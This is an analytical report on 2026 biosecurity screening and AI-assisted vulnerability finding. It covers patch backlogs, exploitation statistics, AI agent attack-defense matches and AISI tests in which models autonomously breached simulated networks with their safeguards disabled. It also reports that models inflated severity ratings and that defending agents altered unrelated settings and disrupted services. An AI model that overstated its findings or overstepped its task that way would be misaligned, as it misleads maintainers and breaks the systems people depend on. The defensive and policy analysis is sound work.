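In IFP's guide, Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande model how the risk falls as more suppliers screen. They find that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% makes little difference, but that security improves rapidly above 50 or 60%. They consider 80% a sensible target.

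Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that their screening catches a dangerous order, and r the chance that a refusal ends the buyer's efforts, through arrest or discouragement. Suppose the buyer can't tell which suppliers screen, chooses one at random, and keeps trying after a refusal unless something stops them. The buyer succeeds on any one attempt with probability 1 − ce and tries again with probability ce(1 − r). The chance of eventual success is therefore:

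(1 − ce) ÷ (1 − ce(1 − r))

If screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, the results are:

| Share of suppliers that screen | A refusal ends the attempt 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

At 20% coverage the buyer nearly always succeeds, however good the police are. In the middle column, raising coverage from 20% to 50% lowers the buyer's chances by 19 points, and raising it from 50% to 80% lowers them by another 27. A free tool that a few conscientious companies adopt therefore adds little security by itself. Security improves most when the last companies join, but they are the least likely to do so voluntarily.

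The table also shows that the buyer would still succeed about half the time if every supplier screened but refusals rarely had consequences. Free software can flag an order, but somebody has to report the buyer and somebody else has to investigate. Monrad and colleagues say that Sentinel Bio now wants to develop ways of passing warnings to law enforcement, which looks like a good use of money given these figures.

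The calculation assumes that the buyer has to guess which suppliers don't screen. With a reliable list of them, the buyer would succeed almost every time, even at 90% coverage. IFP therefore warns governments not to publish lists of suppliers that do screen, because such a list would show buyers who want to evade screening which companies to avoid. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains that, under the November policy, the US health department will nonetheless keep a public list of approved suppliers, which federally funded researchers need in order to know where they may buy.

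Listing the companies that screen makes a purchasing rule workable, but it could also help attackers find companies that don't. The list is an imperfect guide for them because a company missing from it may still screen. A law covering every supplier in the American market would reduce the problem, because no company could legally sell there without screening.

Funding free screening tools has still been worthwhile as preparation for a mandate. Legislators can more easily require screening when no supplier can plausibly call it too expensive, and suppliers that suddenly have to comply need a tool they can install. On this view, the money spent on SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism will produce most of its benefit after the rules take effect, and would have produced much less if governments had never acted.

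The return could also shrink. Monrad and colleagues write that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because new methods can assemble DNA from short pieces. They also write that many current screening procedures may need further repairs because of AI agents. Short pieces have up to five times as many makers as gene-length DNA, and it is harder to tell what a short piece is for. SecureDNA can already check pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms, but no supplier can see what a customer has ordered elsewhere, and efforts to build a shared clearinghouse have only begun. In June 2026 IFP could not find anyone working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

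Sentinel Bio acknowledges that synthesis screening could become less robust than it had hoped. It says it would then adapt its plans, even if that meant giving lower priority to work it has long championed. It has already started a second program on other points of control, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and collections of live pathogens, from which someone could obtain a pathogen without ordering its genome.

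### Finding outbreaks and designing treatments

Other defenses are meant for when prevention fails. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats detection, response and recovery as ways to discourage an attack, because an attacker gains less from a disease that a country can contain. It also examines why existing monitoring systems failed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

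Wastewater is attractive for monitoring because one sample covers thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has paid for a national wastewater program since 2020. In 2022, after polio paralyzed a man in Rockland County, New York, laboratories tested stored sewage and found the virus in samples taken before his diagnosis, which showed that it had been spreading unnoticed. Nobody had been testing the sewage for polio, so the warning came from a patient instead.

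A test for a specific virus can't detect a new one. Metagenomic sequencing can, because it reads all the genetic material in a sample. The nonprofit SecureBio has developed it for wastewater with philanthropic money, including some from Coefficient Giving. A new virus makes up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage. If one fragment in ten million came from the virus, a laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to expect 100 from it. Software then has to find those 100 and assess whether they are dangerous. As in DNA screening, threats are rare and false alarms are a problem. AI may help with that assessment, but a health department also has to be willing to act on it.

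AI has produced more concrete results in designing treatments. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that several groups have designed proteins that bind to influenza or to the virus that causes COVID-19. These proteins could lead to treatments, or capture a pathogen so that a detector can find it.

With US Defense Department funding, a team led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used computer models to redesign an antibody that had stopped working well against the Omicron variant. The team tested 376 candidates in the laboratory and reported in 2024 that one restored the antibody's strength against Omicron and protected mice. Researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a philanthropic research institute, used a group of AI agents to design 92 small antibodies against newer variants, two of which bound better to recent strains. These laboratory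 and mouse results are real but still far from an approved drug.

IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though the vaccination campaign was the fastest in history. Designing the vaccines faster would have shortened that wait only slightly, because trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's defensive uses in biology deserve at least as much attention as its dangers. For funders, that probably means paying for trials and manufacturing capacity as well as AI models.

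## Frontier models in 2026: many flaws found, few repaired

Software security ran into a similar delay in 2026. Finding flaws had always been slow, skilled work, but new AI models made it fast and cheap, and most of the delay shifted to checking and repairing them. These models came from private companies, not from any program that funded defense. The AIxCC teams had found 25 real flaws in the final and 83 in the paid work that followed. By May 2026, after a few months of scanning, Anthropic had listed 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Reviewers, nearly all at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those the model rated serious and confirmed 1,587.

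The new models also did some of the preparation for finding flaws, including writing fuzzing harnesses, which the organizers had supplied in AIxCC. Trail of Bits, which came second in that contest, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable flaws in a heavily reviewed C library, without telling it how. In under a day, the model built a complete set-up for fuzzing the library, with harnesses for a dozen entry points. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) estimates that this would have taken one of the company's specialists two to three weeks.

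### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give defenders a head start. It gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it thought no company could yet prevent the misuse of a model this capable. The launch partners were the Linux Foundation and ten companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. By late May there were about 50 partners.

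Zemlin (2026) reports in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to OpenSSF and its Alpha-Omega project, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, to help maintainers cope with the results. It donated $1 for every $25 it committed in credits, if all the credits are used. Zemlin expects free access to the model to reduce maintainers' work. He runs the Linux Foundation, which received the larger donation.

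Some of the donated money has paid for more searching for flaws. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes a scanning effort that Anthropic's donation made possible. The effort began after Mythos scans of two Apache projects produced detailed, well-reasoned results.

OpenAI has similar programs, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, which give vetted security teams its strongest models for this work.

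In August Anthropic widened access without giving customers direct use of the model. According to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), business customers can have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code. They get a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot ask the model to write an attack. This makes misuse harder, but an attacker could still use a list of unrepaired flaws, so the risk of misuse depends largely on whether customers can scan code they don't maintain.

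Repairs came fastest where the organization that found the flaws also owned the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Businesses using a publicly available model in Anthropic's scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that these businesses were repairing their own code, whereas most open-source repairs have to wait for a volunteer.

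### From a possible flaw to a patch

When Anthropic scans an open-source project, Claude adds each suspected flaw to a list of candidates. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report, which goes privately to the maintainer. Anthropic also sends maintainers some findings without this check, for instance when a project asks for them.

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. The August column below comes from Garrity's (2026) analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which the security company VulnCheck published in early September.

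| | May 22 | Late August | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The August figure for reports may be too low because it comes from a separate ledger that was missing many of the patches on the dashboard.

By November, projects had patched 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May, but the number of unpatched flaws had risen from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Projects patched about 3.4 flaws a day between May and late August and about 3.1 a day after that, so repair did not speed up as more reports arrived. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real backlog is smaller, since some of the unchecked reports must be wrong and some maintainers release patches without announcing them.

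In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, its count missed some unannounced patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November only the last two reasons could explain why flaws reported in the spring were still counted as open.

Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases.

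Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the other 4,100 or so are duplicates, or flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. More reviewers would lead to more reports but not many more repairs, because maintainers are already far behind on the reports they have.

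The backlog also causes trouble with disclosure deadlines. Anthropic follows the usual convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The deadline works well against a company that would otherwise put off a repair, but when a volunteer has a hundred reports waiting, publication could reveal a flaw to attackers before anyone has had time to fix it.

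### Disputes over the counts

Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models that produced them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the prominent security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. He also disputed the widespread belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

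Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Its ledger instead lists a fingerprint of each finding, a string of characters computed from the text of the report. Changing a single letter of the report would change the fingerprint completely. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the fingerprint was listed. This proves that the report existed at that time, but not that the flaw it describes was serious or even real.

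Garrity could not reconcile the ledger, which listed 202 findings as fixed, with the dashboard, which listed 421. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 91% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate (247) than as fixed.

The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding also counts as withdrawn if somebody edits its details, which gives it a new fingerprint. But the same page shows that the 91% is generous too, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another. Garrity was therefore at least partly right to suspect that nobody had checked the records carefully.

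The criticism of severity ratings is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In May, Claude had rated all of the confirmed flaws high or critical, but the outside firms and Anthropic gave only 69% of them those ratings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with other people's, but anyone can check these figures against the ledger.

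A maintainer with 50 reports can't use severity ratings to decide what to repair first if 45 of the reports are rated urgent. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless they get explicit guidance. The best remedy was a document in which the project explains what it treats as a security problem. One cryptography project's documentation sharply reduced false alarms. Woeste drew much the same lesson from the AIxCC findings in Apache POI.

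Results also vary widely between projects. Mythos flagged five flaws in curl, which experts had already searched thoroughly. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms.

### The load on maintainers

Maintainers were struggling before Mythos appeared. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg permanently ended curl's bug bounty because it drew so many worthless AI-written reports. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the problem then changed. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, dates the change to the spring of 2026, when maintainers began to receive many reports of real flaws. Stenberg has since come to value AI tools for finding such flaws.

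A good report takes longer to deal with than a bad one, because somebody has to write a patch. The team behind the OpenSSL encryption library used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August it was receiving about 70. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing program, told GitHub and Microsoft that it takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a report. If OpenSSL's messages take as long, the team now spends 35 to 70 hours a month reading them, compared with five to nine before.

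Companies with paid security staff have had trouble too. In July, GitHub split its bounty program into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) says that more projects are opening a private channel for reports and that researchers are using these channels at a record rate.

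Since September 11, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required organizations that support open-source projects to have a security policy and report flaws that attackers are using. These organizations face no penalties if they don't comply.

In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that the Linux kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

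Those duplicate reports on the Linux list are a nuisance, but they also suggest that people who use the same models now often find the same flaws. Older evidence suggested that such overlap, which Garfinkel and Dafoe studied, was rare. Attackers can use those models too, so unrepaired flaws are now more dangerous and fixing them is more valuable.

A case in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) shows how much a single repair can achieve. OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox with GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers break into popular software. Entrants withdrew five of the six planned attacks on Firefox, presumably because they relied on the same flaw, and nobody broke into Firefox at the contest.

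### Programs that bring the patch

Several programs now pay people to check findings and fix the flaws. OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June 2026 with Trail of Bits, whose engineers ask maintainers what help they want, search the code with OpenAI's models, and check every finding by hand before reporting it. They then write patches and tests in the form the maintainers prefer. In the first week they proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, which accepted 37 of them. Some changes, such as features that maintainers had been meaning to add, had little to do with security.

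The maintainers didn't always need the patches. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours of receiving the reports.

The pilot by GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, was smaller, with 99 reports by November. The scanning system, MDASH, came from a Microsoft team that includes several former members of Team Atlanta, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a repair before anyone contacted the maintainers. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the manual checks took about two days per project. Even if all seven worked full-time on those days, the checks took less than one person-day per report, which many funders could afford.

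| Program | Date | Projects | Flaws reported | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scanning | November 2 | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet | Late October | 70 | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft's pilot | November 15 | 6 | 99 | 55 | 56% |

Help with repairs probably explains part of the difference in the share of reports repaired. The number of reports per project doesn't explain it. Anthropic sent each project an average of seven or eight reports, while Trail of Bits sent 29 and still saw a larger share repaired. Another 213 Trail of Bits reports had a patch waiting for approval.

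The choice of projects probably also explains some of the difference. Patch the Planet works with maintainers who want the help, and a large part of its public list covers just two projects, Scapy and vLLM. The six projects in the pilot already had money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, so they may have had more time than most. Anthropic's program has also produced the most patches in total, and users benefit from the number of repairs rather than the percentage.

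By mid-November, only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes were in an official release. The other 41 were in the project's code, where an attacker could study them, but not yet in the version most people install.

### More findings, more credits

In August, Anthropic announced a Defender Advantage Fund of $35 million in credits. Its grants support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. These are sensible aims, but as TNW points out, credits don't provide maintainers, and they help only projects that already have people to run the model.

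In October Anthropic added OSS Scanner, which sends model-written reports, without human review, to open-source projects that sign up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Anthropic funds the search for flaws but leaves maintainers to check the reports. This may suit a well-staffed project that can filter them with its own AI tools. By November, 63% of all the reports Anthropic had sent to maintainers had gone directly, without an outside firm's check.

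Industry groups have concentrated more on repair. Poireault counts five new coalitions or projects:

| Project | Organizer | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | May |
| Athena | Chainguard | June |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | June |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | Fintech Open Source Foundation | June |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | July |

Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, says that banks with access to the new models came to the company because they had found flaws they were not equipped to fix. Some of the groups serve paying customers first. Lightwell, for example, aims to protect the versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. Volunteers benefit if the repairs are contributed back to the original project, and a public funder could make that a condition of its support.

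### The government's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs federal agencies to strengthen their own systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also has a provision on grants (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). But Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the order created for vulnerability reports, started in July using the federal government's "existing authorities and resources" (White House, 2026).

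Gold Eagle, which is voluntary, is supposed to collect reports, remove duplicates, confirm which flaws are real, and help the government and companies decide what to patch first. The Treasury leads it, with help from the Department of War and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Reports come in through a system run by CERT/CC, the US center for coordinated disclosure.

The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed a month after the launch doubted most of this plan. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said the government can prevent duplicate scanning only among participants, while researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She also said CERT/CC has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A single database of unpatched flaws would also be an obvious target for foreign spies and criminals.

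Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the job well. He said the government should rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships, instead of starting something new. Corridor sells AI security tools, so he has an interest in leaving the work to companies. His point about CISA doesn't depend on that interest, because Congress had already given the agency this role.

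The experts most liked the part of Gold Eagle that begins once a patch exists. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are currently targeting, and could tell a water company which of 200 available patches to install first, or how to protect a machine it can't patch. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, called this a really important role for government. This advice would help the slow organizations that Murphy and Stone worry about. Moussouris wants the program to record a baseline now, because without one nobody will be able to tell whether the program helped.

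### Blocking attacks before the patch arrives

Another approach is to plan for late patches. In November 2026 OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a free Linux tool that blocks an attack until the operator can install the patch. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool* (2026) explains how it works.

Suppose a hospital needs two weeks to test a patch for its appointment server. An AI agent reproduces the attack and writes a small program, called a shield, that blocks the behavior the attack depends on. The agent then checks that ordinary requests still get through. Once the hospital's staff approve the shield, it runs in the Linux kernel without a restart, so patients can keep booking appointments. The hospital stops using the shield when the patch is in place.

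In a controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's Codex agent worked against a real exploit. Nobody yet knows how well shields hold up in ordinary use, and one that is too narrow could fail just as a narrow patch can. Somebody also has to install Shirudo and approve each shield. A hospital with a good security team and a slow testing process could gain a lot from it, but one that missed its patches because nobody was in charge of them would probably miss the shields too.

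## What attack data and controlled tests show about the balance

A patch or other defense makes people safer only if it stops an attack that would otherwise have worked. Nobody can count such attacks, because failed attempts often leave no trace and many victims don't report attacks. Researchers instead track which flaws attackers use and how soon they use them, or have AI agents attack and defend test machines.

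### From 63 days to minus seven

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reports the most alarming figures. In 2018, attackers first used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average had moved to one day before the patch by 2024, and Mandiant estimates seven days before it for 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes this to mean that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists.

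AI can't explain most of the fall. Of the 70-day drop since 2018, 64 days came by 2024, when the AIxCC semifinalists together found only 37% of the planted flaws. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

Average time-to-exploit can also get worse when defenders do better. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, five of them 20 days before the patch and five 40 days after it. The mean is 10 days. If everyone then starts patching promptly, attackers abandon the five late attacks because they no longer work. Attackers now use half as many flaws, but the mean has dropped to −20 days. A falling average may therefore mean that attackers are faster, or that their easy late attacks no longer work.

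### How a median of 80 days fits with a mean below zero

VulnCheck found that late attacks still work very well. It counted 495 flaws that first showed evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

Mandiant counts days from the patch's release, while VulnCheck counts from the flaw's publication in the CVE catalogue. The two companies also use different averages, and a few very early attacks can pull a mean below zero without changing the median. If attackers first used five flaws at −330, −65, 80, 120 and 160 days, the mean would be −7 and the median 80.

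But these differences are not enough, given how many old flaws VulnCheck counts. The figures below come from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's analysis.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
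| 1 to 2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

Even if every flaw in the later rows took the shortest time its row allows, those flaws alone would push the 2026 mean above 260 days. The mean could be −7 only if attackers had used the 116 early flaws, on average, more than three years before publication. Mandiant must therefore be averaging a different set of flaws, probably one with far fewer old ones. Kutscher doesn't say which flaws went into the average. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's data are in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of those are in WordPress plugins.

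So both figures can be right. Mandiant's figure suggests that attackers often exploit the flaws it tracks before a patch is available. VulnCheck's wider collection includes many flaws that attackers began exploiting only months or years after publication.

The drop in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days is less worrying than it sounds. In both periods, attackers had used just under 40% of the flaws by the end of the first month. The difference is among the flaws used later, as the share more than a year old fell from 36% to 30%. An increase in new disclosures could cause that by giving attackers more recent flaws to choose from, even if no attacker worked faster.

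The second row of the table does look worse. Attackers first used 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication in six months of 2026, almost as many as the 80 in all of 2025. Attackers may be using published information faster, or defenders may be publishing more flaws before attackers find them, which would move those flaws from the first row to the second. The share that attackers used by the day of publication fell, which is consistent with the second explanation, but six months of data aren't enough to settle the question.

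The bottom three rows may matter most to a funder. They contain 148 flaws that had been public for more than a year before the first known attack. Installing a patch, where one existed, would have stopped most of those attacks.

### A smaller share of a larger number

Garrity also divides the number of newly exploited flaws by the number published in the same period. The ratio fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, from about 1.9% in the previous six months and a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

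The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell even though the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%, because the number of published flaws rose by 45%. In round numbers that fit these rates, 450 exploited flaws out of 24,000 became 495 out of 34,800. If researchers used AI to publish another 10,000 flaws that no attacker would use, the share would fall again without making anyone safer.

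The ratio also compares flaws from different years. Many of the exploited flaws were old, and attackers may not use many of the newly published ones until 2027 or later. Garrity therefore thinks it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with disclosure.

A count of exploited flaws doesn't measure the number of attacks either. A flaw used once counts the same as one used against 10,000 websites. The count also depends on who is looking. VulnCheck's decoy machines, set up to attract attackers, recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed only 12 of those 61 in its catalogue of exploited flaws. Garrity links much of the growth since 2024 to security companies that began cataloguing flaws in WordPress plugins on a large scale, so part of the increase may be due to better record-keeping.

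By mid-November, VulnCheck had counted 100,000 flaws published in 2026, of which 1,363 were known to have been used in attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The ratio was still 1.4%, but if the two counts are comparable, the number of newly exploited flaws more than doubled, from about 83 a month in the first half of the year to about 190 a month after that. The article doesn't explain how the 1,363 relates to the earlier 495, so the increase may partly reflect a different way of counting.

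### Flaws that defenders found with AI

Attackers have used AI-discovered flaws from the first half of 2026 at about the same rate as all flaws, despite a common fear that AI tools for finding flaws will supply attackers. Garrity combined two lists of flaws whose discoverers had credited AI, one of them from researchers at Berkeley. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws from that period, or 1.3%. Only one of the 126 published flaws from Anthropic's scanning was known to have been used in an attack.

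With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.2%. Many of the flaws were also very new. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that the main programs, including Project Glasswing, started only in April and May, and attackers often take months to use a flaw.

The bigger problem is that attackers don't report the flaws they find, and most of the 1,061 flaws came from people who wanted them fixed. The 1.3% is some evidence that publishing AI-found flaws had not given attackers unusually useful material by June, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use AI to find flaws themselves. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far doesn't support the hype about AI and flaw-finding, and that stronger models are for now more likely to help defenders. The first conclusion was fair for early 2026, but VulnCheck's data don't include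 the information about attackers needed to support the second.

### Old weaknesses, new tools

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has followed the same question through 2026. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still saw no such rise in exploitation in early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), although the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

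Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that security teams had built to test their own defenses, which made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

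The two November statements don't necessarily conflict. Some AI-assisted attacks may have replaced attacks that people used to carry out by hand. Also, a count like VulnCheck's includes each flaw only once, so it could stay the same even if attackers used the same old flaws much more often.

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests that attackers have not rushed to find new flaws with AI because the old ones still work and criminals avoid unnecessary effort. This is one analyst's opinion, but it fits the long tail in VulnCheck's table. If it is right, the slow organizations that Murphy and Stone describe are most at risk.

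Attackers can also get in without exploiting software flaws. Among the 2025 break-ins where Mandiant could identify the way in, 32% began with an exploited flaw, so even perfect patching would not have prevented the other two-thirds or so. In 11%, someone talked a victim into granting access over the phone, and 6% began with a deceptive email.

David Chismon, who oversees security architecture at the NCSC, expects AI to favor attackers because defenders can't yet let it act as freely. A defender's AI could break a system that people depend on. A 2025 experiment gives some idea of how much this constraint matters.

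### AI agents on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had AI agents play 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and they had 15 minutes. Every agent ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so neither side had the better AI. The 23 matches gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defense:

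| Result | Teams | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and all services stayed up | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

In the first two rows, defenders did almost twice as well as attackers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But repairing one flaw is a low standard, since the attacker can use another. More than half of the teams that repaired a flaw also lost some service during the match. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and people sometimes had to redirect them.

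Defenders did slightly worse than attackers by the stricter standards, but neither difference is statistically significant. The sample is too small to rule out a large advantage. For the standard that requires services to stay up, the results are consistent with anything from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers.

Although only 15.2% of the 46 machines met the strictest standard, attackers got into just 13. Most of the other 33 missed the standard because the defender had repaired nothing or a service had gone down. The most common outcome was a draw in which neither team captured anything and both kept their services running.

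The conditions favored defenders in one respect, because they fully controlled their own machines from the start, while attackers had only a network address. Fifteen minutes is very little time for either job, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than the one in the test. Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which built the agents, and the paper recommends that defenders adopt open-source tools of this kind. The company would gain less from reporting how often its defending agents interrupted a service, so that part of the result is probably the most trustworthy.

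### A simulated network with nobody on watch

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks by themselves. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much better protected network, where AISI had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median cost as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra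 and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

However, the network had no active defenders. Its machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI agent watched for alarms, cut off suspicious connections or changed stolen passwords. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, had no real users or cloud services, and lacked the latest patches.

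The test had no defenders, which matters most when applying its results to organizations with good security teams. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a team on duty around the clock plenty of time to notice something. Most organizations are slower. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organizations that discovered a break-in themselves took about nine days, so an attack of this length would have ended long before they noticed it. Real intruders try to hide, though, and the test gave the models less incentive to do so.

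The tests are strong evidence that attackers' costs have fallen. The offense-defense balance also depends on what a defender would have to spend to stop the attack, which AISI didn't measure. It could do so by having a security team with its own AI tools defend the same network, and recording what each side spent. A network's owner could also pay $168 to find the way in before an attacker does, although closing it would cost extra.

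### The price of patching faster

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes Google's finding that hackers use language models and AI agents to work backward from a security patch to the flaw it repairs, and then exploit that flaw. Murphy and Stone had shown that this was possible with a 2024 model. The report gives no figure for how often hackers do it.

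A 2025 case fits the pattern. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before a patch existed, and three more began attacking it after Microsoft released patches. The newcomers may have learned how to exploit the flaw from the patches, or they may just have heard about it in the news.

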